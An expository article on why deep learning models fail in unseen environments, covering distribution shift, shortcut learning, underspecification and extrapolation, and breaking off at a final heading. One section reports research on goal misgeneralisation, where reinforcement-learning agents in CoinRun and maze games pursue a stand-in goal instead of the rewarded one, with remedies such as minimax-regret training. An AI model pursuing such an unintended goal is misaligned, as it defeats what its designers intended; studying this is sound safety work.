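# Why deep learning models trained in one environment fail in unseen ones, and how few new samples partly close the gap

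## What an environment is, and how the gap between environments is measured

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that fits large neural networks to examples. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input, such as an X-ray image, into an output, such as a diagnosis. Engineers train it by running it on examples with known answers and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the average error. The trained network usually does well on new examples of the same kind, but often does much worse on examples from another hospital, city or make of sensor.

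*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets in which such failures arise in practice. One is for detecting tumours in images of tissue. A network scored 93.2% on new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but 70.3% on images from a different hospital.

An environment, or domain, is a setting that generates data with its own joint distribution of inputs and correct answers, meaning how often each input occurs with each answer. A model is trained on data from the source environment and then used in a different one, the target environment. Analysts partly choose where to draw the boundaries between environments. Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, treat every drilled well as an environment because wells differ in known ways, such as length and bit diameter, and uncertain ones, such as the rock and the fatigue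 of the bit. Koh and colleagues count five environments in their tumour data, one per hospital, and 120,084 in a dataset of molecules, one per chemical scaffold.

### Error on a sample and error in an environment

What training lowers is an average over a finite sample. Write $\ell(f(x), y)$ for the loss, a number that scores the answer of model $f$ to input $x$ against the correct answer $y$. In the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. In the standard formulation, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, also use, the engineer wants a low population risk, the expected loss over everything that a distribution $P$ can produce:

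$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The engineer has only $n$ examples from $P$, however, and so minimises the average loss over those examples in its place. This average is called the empirical risk:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

A model can have no training error and still fail on new inputs. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that if every training input is unique, a network can reach zero training error by storing the answers and looking them up, which doesn't help with a new input. Engineers therefore hold back some of the data as a test set and measure the error rate there. With $n$ fresh examples, the standard error of that rate is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, so 2,500 examples are enough to keep one standard error within one percentage point, and 10,000 are enough for two. A bound that holds for any finite sample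 requires about 15,000. These guarantees apply only to a single model chosen without looking at the test set. They no longer hold if an engineer tries twenty models on the same test data, or designs the next model after seeing the last one's score.

The test examples must also come from the distribution in which the model will work, and this condition fails when a model moves to a new environment. Nickel (2024) explains in *No Free Delivery Service* that when the condition holds, the test validates any model, with no assumptions about how the model works or what the world is like. If the examples come from somewhere else, inferring the target error requires assumptions about how the two distributions are related, and the same test cannot check those assumptions. Nickel's example is a recommender system, where the ratings on file cover items that the system had already selected for users,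 but the task covers every pairing of a user with an item.

A model $f$ has a risk $R_S(f)$ in the source environment and a risk $R_T(f)$ in the target. Held-out source data estimate only $R_S(f)$. For a model $f_S$ trained on source data, the cross-environment gap is $R_T(f_S) - R_S(f_S)$, its error in the target minus its error on fresh data from the source.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

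Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distributions of source and target data. The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and answers $y$ can be factored in two ways. The first is $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, how often each input occurs times the probability of each answer given that input. The second is $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, how often each answer occurs times the distribution of inputs with that answer. Researchers usually classify shifts by which of these factors differs between source and target.

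Under covariate shift, inputs occur with different frequencies in the source and target environments, but each input keeps the same correct answer. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of two social media platforms that carry different mixtures of posts, though a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either. This shift can hurt a network because it has fitted the common source inputs closely and the rare ones loosely, and the target may consist largely of the rare ones. A model that was right on every possible input would be unaffected.

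The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) illustrates the other two kinds with medical examples. Under label shift, the proportions of the answers change, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. In a pandemic, the disease causes the same symptoms but more people have it, so a person with those symptoms is more likely to be ill with it. Suppose that 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a certain cough. A person with the cough has an 8% chance of being ill when 1% of the population is ill, and a 69% chance when 20% is. Under concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes, so the same input has a different correct answer, or its possible answers have different odds. After 2020, certain patchy patterns on a chest X-ray that were once labelled bacterial pneumonia might be labelled COVID-19 pneumonia.

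The cough example shows that the categories overlap, since label shift also changes the probability of an answer given the input. Unlike the other kinds, label shift can be corrected with arithmetic once someone knows the new proportions of answers. Real environments also mix kinds of shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, writes that covariate shift and label shift are probably the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, but that critics have found neither sufficient on its own for common tasks. He analyses a form of shift that includes both.

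When both the inputs and the odds of each answer given an input change between environments, their effects on the loss can be separated. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the change in average loss into two terms. The first is the change from replacing the source's inputs with the target's while keeping the source's odds, and the second is the change from then replacing the source's odds with the target's. But the target may contain inputs that never occur in the source, and the source's odds are undefined for those inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proves that the average of the source's odds over the target's inputs is then arbitrary, because any values can be filled in for the missing odds without contradicting the source distribution.

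Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid this problem by comparing answers only on inputs that both environments share. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the frequencies of an input in source and target, they weight it in proportion to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, which is large only when both frequencies are large. In practice, they train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and give most weight to the inputs it cannot reliably assign to either.

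One example is a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it is right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. One method divides this drop in accuracy into three parts. The first arises because Maryland has more of the kinds of people whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia, and reweighting the West Virginia data may fix it. The second arises because people with the same demographics have different odds of employment in the two states, which may require new labelled data or additional variables. The third comes from groups that are rare in West Virginia, and the remedy is to survey those groups in Maryland.

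### Avoidable loss and difference in difficulty

A division by cause leaves open how well any model could do in the target. Some places are simply harder: wheat heads are more difficult to pick out in a photograph when the plants stand close together, whichever fields the detector learned from. To separate difficulty from the effect of moving, one needs a target-trained reference $f_T$, a model trained on plentiful target data. The gap then splits in two:

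$$R_T(f_S) - R_S(f_S) = [R_T(f_S) - R_T(f_T)] + [R_T(f_T) - R_S(f_S)]$$

The first bracket is the avoidable gap, the error that better knowledge of the target would remove. The second is the difference in difficulty between the environments, which is negative when the target is easier.

Adaptation can only be expected to work on the first bracket, so that is the right yardstick for it. If $f_n$ is the model after adjustment with $n$ labelled target samples, the recovered fraction is

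$$\frac{R_T(f_S) - R_T(f_n)}{R_T(f_S) - R_T(f_T)}$$

In a hypothetical example, a network that reads scans has 5% error at the hospital where it was trained and 25% at a new site, so the cross-environment gap is 20 points. A network trained on thousands of scans from the new site has 10% error there. Of the 20 points, 15 are therefore avoidable (25 minus 10), and the other 5 are due to harder scans (10 minus 5). Engineers adjust the first network with 20 labelled scans from the new site, and its error there falls to 16%. The adjustment removes 9 of the 15 avoidable points, a recovered fraction of 60%. Dividing by the whole gap would give 45%, but that would count against the method 5 points that remained even after training on thousands of scans from the new site.

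The wheat images show how much the split matters. Koh and colleagues trained a detector on European fields, and it scored 77.1% on new European images and 51.2% on other continents, an apparent gap of 26 points. They then replaced some of the European training images with images from the target fields, keeping the training set the same size, and tested on the remaining target images. The detector with mixed training scored 63.3% and the European one 49.6%, so just under 14 points, about half of the apparent gap, were avoidable. The avoidable share varied a good deal from field to field. At a Canadian site the two detectors scored 78.3% and 77.1%, while in one set of American images they scored 48.9% and 17.9%.

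Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, make the same split for language tasks, using scores instead of the errors in the formula above. They start with a hypothetical model that scores 90 in the domain it was trained on and 75 in each of two new domains. A model trained in the first new domain would score 80 there, and one trained in the second would score 70. The observed drop is 15 points in both cases, but only 5 of those points are avoidable in the first domain, and in the second the original model scores 5 points higher than the one trained there.

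They then used 21 models to measure more than 14,000 shifts between settings such as product categories and groups of Wikipedia topics. For models trained on the source domain, the difference in difficulty accounted for 96% of the variation in observed drops when the task was to generate questions, and 27% when it was to judge sentiment about particular aspects of a product or service. Some of this follows by definition, because the difference in difficulty is one of the two terms that make up the observed drop. Even so, a large drop on a single deliberately hard test set is weak evidence of a failure to transfer. A higher score doesn't rule out such a failure either. In many of their shifts, the target was easier and the score rose, but the model still did worse than one trained on the target domain would have.

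The reference is the hardest part of this scheme to obtain because it requires enough target data to train a model. Koh and colleagues had too little in all ten of their datasets to train on the target alone, so they mixed it with source data. They note that a model that has to fit both environments may understate what is achievable. *BREEDS* (2020), a set of image tasks in which the test images belong to subclasses absent from training, includes references trained only on target data. A source-trained network with only its last layer retrained on target data performed worse than these references.

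Test data are also scarce. With 100 labelled test scans at the new site in the invented example, the 16% would have a standard error of nearly 4 points, about a quarter of the avoidable gap. The fraction of the avoidable gap closed also becomes unstable when that gap is close to zero. It is negative if the adjustment made the model worse, and it can exceed 100% because the adapted model, unlike the reference, also learned from the source data.

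### Random splits and left-out environments

Much published work doesn't measure the gap. Researchers pool data from several sites, shuffle them, train on most and test on the rest. Every site then appears in both the training and test sets, so the test estimates error in the pooled source, with no unseen target environment. A network can still score well if it relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer only at the training sites.

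Shuffling also often puts near-copies of test samples into the training set. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained networks to recognise a person's location in a disused silver mine from a smartphone's magnetic readings. They tested 112 configurations in three ways and averaged precision over the 95 location classes. The median across configurations was 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 on a phone that had contributed no training data, and 0.532 on a new person with a new phone. The networks read windows of up to 700 consecutive measurements. Two windows of that length that start one measurement apart share 699 measurements, so a random split puts a near-copy of most test windows into the training set.

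The random split was also useless for choosing among the models. Leaving aside 16 configurations that failed everywhere, its ranking of the models did not correlate with the rankings on new phones or new people, although those two rankings agreed closely with each other.

The same thing happens with photographs of rubbish. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) compares two versions of one network, one trained from scratch and one first trained on a large and varied dataset (pretraining). Their scores differed by 1.8 points on a random split of the images, but by 18.4 points on objects that had not appeared in any training photograph, because the version trained from scratch fell from 98.2% to 79.5%.

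The stricter test in these studies only approximates actual use. *ReLaG* (2026) checks how good the approximation is, using artificial sequences that come in families and whose true values are known. Under a random split, 98.4% of the test sequences had a close relative in the training data, and predictions correlated with the true values at 0.86. On separate data that represented real use, the correlation was 0.74. Splits that kept relatives together gave estimates close to 0.74.

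To estimate how well a model will perform in an unseen environment, a researcher with $k$ environments trains $k$ models, each on all environments but one, tests each on the environment left out, and averages the results. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, this assumes that the available environments and the future one are drawn from the same distribution. If the future environment is more unusual than any of the available ones, the average will overestimate performance there.

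*Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* applies the procedure to respiratory infections at seven hospitals. The main score, which weights all pathogens equally, was 31% lower than in ordinary internal validation, and the score at the best hospital was 2.8 times that at the worst. All seven hospitals are in Sichuan and follow the same surveillance protocol, so a hospital elsewhere would be a harder test.

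Accuracy does not always fall much when a model is tested on a site left out of training. *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion of rs-fMRI and sMRI Derivatives* reports 74.8% accuracy in recognising attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from brain scans on a shuffled split, and 75.8% when each of seven sites was left out in turn. For depression, *Intelligent diagnosis of major depressive disorder with edge convolution and contrastive learning* reports corresponding accuracies of 67.8% and 66.2% across ten sites. These models had trained on six and nine other sites, which differs from training at a single hospital and testing elsewhere. They were also not very accurate even on the shuffled split, so they perhaps had little site-specific advantage to lose.

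*CITYREP* (2026), a benchmark for predicting features of cities such as population, finds that random splits raise scores on most tasks because neighbouring places resemble each other, and that they raise scores most where the measurements are dense. Random splits measure how well a model fills gaps within an area already surveyed, so they suit an agency that wants to fill such gaps but not one that wants to map a city without a survey. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the choice of split depends on what the evaluation is for.

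### What data the target supplies

How much engineers can do about the gap depends on what target data they have before deployment. If they have none, they can only train on several source environments and hope that what these share also holds in the target. This is domain generalisation, and the model is then used zero-shot in the target. If they have unlabelled target data, they can see which inputs are common there and adjust the training to match, which is unsupervised domain adaptation. They cannot detect concept shift from unlabelled inputs alone, because the correct answers can change without the inputs changing. With a handful to a few hundred labelled target samples, they can adjust the trained model directly. This is few-shot adaptation, usually done by fine-tuning, which continues the training on the new data.

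The wells studied by Yahia and colleagues show why these situations arise. Their model estimates harmful vibration at the drill bit from measurements at the surface. Any new well produces surface measurements as soon as drilling starts, so unlabelled data are free. Labels require measuring the vibration with costly sensors down the hole, and without special wired pipe the detailed readings are available only after drilling has finished.

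Studies do not always keep to the setting they name. Every training method has options, such as how long to train, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that some papers on domain generalisation omit how these were chosen. Choosing the options that score best in the target uses labelled target data, so the result is not zero-shot. In their own comparison, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report results obtained this way separately and allow each method only 20 checks of the target score.

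## Rules that hold only in the training environment

A network can fail in a new environment because many rules fit the source data, and training does not test whether the one it learns holds elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with small pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A simple network could tell stars from moons in new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

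The training pictures could be classified by at least three features: the object's shape, its position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People expect the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours it, and the network had learned to use position. Moving the shapes produces covariate shift, but a network that had learned shape would still have classified them correctly.

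The usual explanation of such failures is that several rules fit the source data about equally well, training tends to find the one that is easiest to learn, and that rule often holds only in the training environment. Each of these three premises needs its own evidence. A simpler possibility to consider first is that the local rule fits the source data better than any other available rule.

### A shortcut that is the best rule at home

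Suppose a network must choose between two equally common answers using two input features. Feature A agrees with the correct answer 90% of the time in every environment. Feature B is an artefact, such as a mark that staff at one hospital tend to put on scans of ill patients. Feature B agrees with the correct answer 95% of the time in the source and 20% of the time in the target. Given the correct answer, the two features are independent.

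The best rule for the source adds up the evidence. Each feature counts for the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is $\ln(0.90/0.10) = \ln 9 = 2.20$ for A and $\ln(0.95/0.05) = \ln 19 = 2.94$ for B. If $a$ and $b$ are $+1$ when the feature points to "ill" and $-1$ when it points to "healthy", then

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{ill})}{P(\text{healthy})} = 2.20\,a + 2.94\,b$$

Since 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the total always has the sign of $b$. The rule therefore makes the same predictions as a rule that used B alone, and scores 95% in the source and 20% in the target. A rule that used A alone would score 90% in both.

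Features A and B disagree in 140 of 1,000 source cases. B is right in 95 of these and A in 45, so a model that follows B gets 50 more cases right than one that follows A. In 1,000 target cases, the features disagree in 740, and A is right in 720 of them. The model that follows B therefore drops from 95% accuracy in the source environment to 20% in the target, a gap of 75 points. Following A would give 90% in the target, as would training on plentiful target data, so 70 of those points are avoidable.

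Training has succeeded here in finding the most accurate rule for the data, and more source data would only reinforce that rule. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar result for a class of regression models that penalise large weights. Setting the penalty to minimise error on new source data leaves the model partly dependent on the spurious feature.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such failures structural, because a model has to use the artefact to perform best in the training environment. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information outside the photograph. In a clinic that uses the network to help make that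 judgement, doctors won't have marked the spots yet.

If B agreed with the answer only 90% of the time in the source, following A or B would score the same there, so source accuracy would give no reason to prefer either. If B agreed 85% of the time, A would be the better guide, and a network would have no statistical reason to follow B.

Definitions of a shortcut differ on such cases. Geirhos and colleagues count any feature that works on fresh source data and fails elsewhere, which includes B. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires that the feature add information about the answer in training and none in deployment. B would not quite qualify, because at 20% agreement its opposite still helps predict the answer in the target. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) compares two features on inputs where they conflict.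 This test is practical, although such inputs make up only 14% of the source data in the example.

### Models that tie on source data

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score about equally well on new data from the training environment. Their simplest example is an epidemic model whose two unknowns are the daily rate $\beta$ at which an infected person infects others and the number of days $D$ that people stay infectious. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference.

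Suppose cases grow by about 10% a day. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with 5 infectious days fits this growth, and so does a rate of 0.15 with 20 infectious days. Under the standard equations, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 30% with the second. The forecast depends on the values the fitting started from.

Networks have millions of adjustable weights, and the same team tested whether it matters in practice which of several equally good settings training produces. They trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. On new photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation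 of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

Pretraining didn't remove the problem. Thirty copies of a larger network, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, differed by 0.1 points on ordinary photographs but by 1.9 points on low-contrast ones. Ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease also varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set.

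Models trained by the same procedure can differ in what they rely on as well as in how accurate they are. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions' judgements correlated with human ones at between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. Some versions therefore relied on gender stereotypes much more than others.

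This is good evidence that several rules fit, but it explains only part of the error. The spread of 2.4 points is small compared with the roughly 56 points that all 50 image networks lost on pixelated photographs. The true range is probably wider, because changing the seed reveals only a few of the rules that fit, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, something made all the networks do worse. They may all tend toward certain rules, or pixelated images may be too unlike the training data.

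*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether it helps to train many copies of a network from different random seeds and keep the one that does best under stress. It measures how often one can prove that small changes to an input will not alter a network's answer, and tests whether copies that do well on one test set also do well on another. The correlation between the two test sets was at least 96.6% for networks that classify handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for networks trained on images of frost on Mars.

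### Why training favours what is easy to learn

Training favors whichever feature a network learns first. With the usual classification loss, the push that an example gives to the network's output equals 1 minus the probability the network already assigns to the correct answer. Suppose an untrained network assigns 0.5 to each correct answer, then learns feature B first and assigns 0.95 to whatever B indicates. The push from each example on which B is right drops from 0.5 to 0.05. Those examples make up 95% of the data in the training environment, leaving little to strengthen feature A.

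*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes this process and adds that the network then tends to memorise the exceptions. It attributes this to the training objective, which rewards any way of telling the answers apart. It proposes using a generative classifier instead, which learns what inputs with each answer look like.

Which feature a network learns first depends largely on how simple the feature is. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarises earlier proofs of this. If a single threshold on a feature separates the answers, successive examples push its weight in the same direction, so it grows steadily. If the feature needs several thresholds, the updates to its weight fluctuate. In those earlier studies, networks relied on the simple feature even when the complex one predicted better.

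*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a small two-layer network. The true rule is "one or the other but not both", so neither of the two relevant inputs predicts the answer by itself, while a third input correlates with the answer directly but is not part of the true rule. The third input competes with the true rule during training, and the network always learns the third input instead if its correlation with the answer is as strong as possible. This matters for repairs such as refitting the last layer, which depend on the network having learned the true feature as well.

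Shortcuts cannot always be defended as statistically optimal. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) tests this defence by separately varying how well a feature predicts the answer and how easily a network can extract it (its availability). Deep networks relied on available features more than the statistically best classifier would. The study also derives this bias mathematically for a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, but not for a linear one. So a network may well follow B in the version of the example where B is right only 85% of the time.

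Outside such experiments, the two properties are harder to separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut becomes more available the more closely it tracks the answer. It also found that its measure can miss a shortcut the network learns late if the network learns another one early.

Researchers disagree about where the preference for shortcuts comes from. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some trace it to the training algorithm, while others find it in networks with random weights and attribute it to the functions that the network's units compute. The network's design also matters in some cases. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have used position to tell stars from moons. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026), a theoretical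 paper on reasoning in language models, assumes that shortcuts take much less effort to learn and derives its conclusions from that assumption.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn the preference into a prediction about the amount of data. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the source answers. A description has a fixed cost, the number of bits $L$ needed to state the rule, and a running cost, the number of extra bits $D$ per example because the rule predicts less well than the best possible one. With $N$ examples the total is $L + N D$. If the rule that transfers is longer to state but predicts better, it becomes the cheaper choice once $N$ exceeds

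$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{transfer}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{transfer}}}$$

For example, if the rule that transfers takes 2,000 more bits to state and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch comes at 20,000 examples. In the example with features A and B, there is no switch because B predicts better in the source, which makes the denominator negative.

Researchers trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one version of the task, the digit's colour also predicted the answer, but less reliably than its shape. Networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more. In another version, each image carried one of a set of watermarks that predicted the answer better than shape did, but the networks had to memorise the watermarks one by one. These networks used shape when trained on a moderate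 amount of data and switched to the watermarks when trained on a large amount, so more data from the same environments made them less reliable in others.

The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across settings. This is a close fit, though the task is artificial and its features are cleanly separable. The researchers measured a rule's complexity by how quickly a network learns it when nothing else is informative. The experiment therefore shows that ease of learning predicts which rule a network will use, but it is weaker evidence about what makes a rule easy to learn.

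### Whether the easy rule is local

Under this mechanism, the easy rule can also hold outside the training environment. In the watermark example, the simpler rule was the one that transferred. Whether an easy rule holds elsewhere depends on how the data was produced, and combining data from several places can create a rule that holds only in the combined data.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) documented a case of this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one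 without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from recognising the hospital. Ranking patients only by which of the two hospitals they attended, without using the images, already gives an AUC of 0.861. Another network could identify the hospital from the X-ray in more than 99.9% of cases at both. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

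Geirhos and colleagues go too far when they write that this network predicted well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from cannot help to rank patients within that hospital, yet the combined network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, close to the 0.802 and 0.750 of networks trained on each hospital alone. It also did at least as well in Indiana as either of those networks. The shortcut made the combined test score much higher than the network's ability to read X-rays justified, but these figures don't show that the shortcut made its readings in Indiana worse.

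In a further experiment on that question, Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with a pneumonia rate of 5% in each set. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals, and trained a network on each set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
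| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it did at the training hospitals, which is strong evidence that it used the hospital as a clue. The evidence that this harmed it in Indiana is weaker. All four networks trained with unequal rates scored lower there than the one trained with equal rates, but the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% intervals for the lowest score (0.552 to 0.730) and the equal-rate network's score (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

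Such clues can exist even within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

A shortcut can also hold in every hospital and still fail the patients who most need a diagnosis. Zech and colleagues mention the tubes that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube may score well where patients are already being treated, but miss those who have not yet been treated. Because the shortcut fails at an earlier stage of care, testing the network at another hospital would not necessarily reveal the problem.

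### Agents and the moved coin

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, which trains a system, called an agent, to choose actions that earn reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) study agents that keep their skills in a new environment but use them to pursue a goal other than the one rewarded in training. They call this goal misgeneralisation, and it can happen even if the designers specified the reward correctly.

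In one experiment, researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the 100,000 generated levels used for training. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agents still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

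In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to show how often an agent collects the coin in passing, did so in 55.50%. The share of levels in which an agent gets the coin is therefore a poor measure of whether it has learned to seek the coin.

During training, "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor either rule. One part of the system was trained to choose actions and another to estimate future reward, and the two parts learned different rules. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it did so in all 114 trials, even though the estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall.

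Features other than position can also stand in for the goal. In a maze, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, they rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agent tended to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although it could not use them all.

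In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made agents go for it much more often, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In a maze game, however, where Langosco and colleagues placed cheese within a region around one corner, the agent continued to rely on location until that region was quite large.

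In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why it may not be enough to include a few training levels in which the intended goal and its stand-in call for different behaviour. Let $\alpha$ be the share of such levels, with the total reward in each level scaled to between 0 and 1. An agent that follows the stand-in everywhere then falls short of the best possible average reward by at most $\alpha$. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within $\varepsilon$ of that best average, it can produce such an agent whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. This shows only that the failure is possible, since the proof makes no assumption about which goal is easier to learn.

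They observed the failure in experiments, training agents in three maze games with $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, agents followed the stand-in until $\alpha$ reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy that makes the informative levels more frequent by favouring levels with high regret, where the agent gets far less reward than the best possible agent would. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from its usual corner, so training concentrates on those levels. In that game, all versions of the method prevented the failure when only 1% of the original levels were informative.

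The method needs a good estimate of the best possible reward. In the game with keys and chests, one version used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level as its estimate. The agent rarely did well by chance in the levels that mattered, so this version underestimated their regret and did worse than ordinary training. The method also cannot help if no training level separates the two goals and it cannot generate one that does.

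## Conditions that never occurred in the training data

A network follows a shortcut because the source data support it, but it can also fail on inputs unlike any in the source, for which the data support no particular answer. Two models $f$ and $g$ that agree on every input that can occur in the source, but differ on the rest, have the same loss on any source sample. So $R_S(f) = R_S(g)$, and the data give no reason to prefer either model. If a share $q$ of target inputs never occurs in the source, the models' target error rates can differ by as much as $q$. With $q$ at 10%, a model that is right on every input that can occur in the source could have any target error from 0 to 10%, and more source data would not narrow that range.

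### Interpolation, extrapolation and translocation

Suppose a hospital's training data cover patients aged 20 to 60 but include nobody aged 37. A model interpolates when it makes a prediction for a 37-year-old, because that age is within the range of the data, but it extrapolates for an 80-year-old, who is outside that range.

The distinction is harder to apply when inputs have many parts. One formal definition counts an input as inside the range if it is a weighted average of training inputs. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* that this is difficult to check for something as complicated as the atmosphere. An input can also be new even though each of its parts is familiar. When a storm flooded Dubai in April 2024, the low-level wind and humidity were each within the range previously recorded there, but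 together they carried more moisture northward than ever before in the record.

Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a weather model might forecast an event stronger than any in the local record. It might extrapolate from weaker events in the same place, or it might use what it learned from events of the same kind elsewhere that were at least as strong. They call the second translocation. A correct forecast alone does not show which one the model used, because either would produce it.

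### How networks continue beyond their data

Many networks are built from units that output zero when their total input is negative and the total itself otherwise. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so it continues in a straight line far enough from the data. Suppose one learns to fit $y = x^2$ almost perfectly on examples between $-1$ and $1$. The curve has a slope of 2 at $x = 1$, and if the network continues at that slope, it gives 5 at $x = 3$, where the right answer is 9. A network whose units level off for large inputs can also fit the examples almost perfectly, but it eventually gives a constant answer as $x$ moves away from them.

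The loss also biases weather models toward ordinary conditions. Many of these models minimise squared error, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees, the best forecast by this measure is 35. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues that forecasts of events beyond the training range fall short by an amount that grows with the distance beyond it, and that the rate of growth depends on the loss and the training data but not on the architecture, provided the network is large enough. *WIND* (2026) describes a related effect in long runs, where AI weather models started in a warmer climate than the one in the training data drift back toward the old climate.

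### A weather model retrained without strong cyclones

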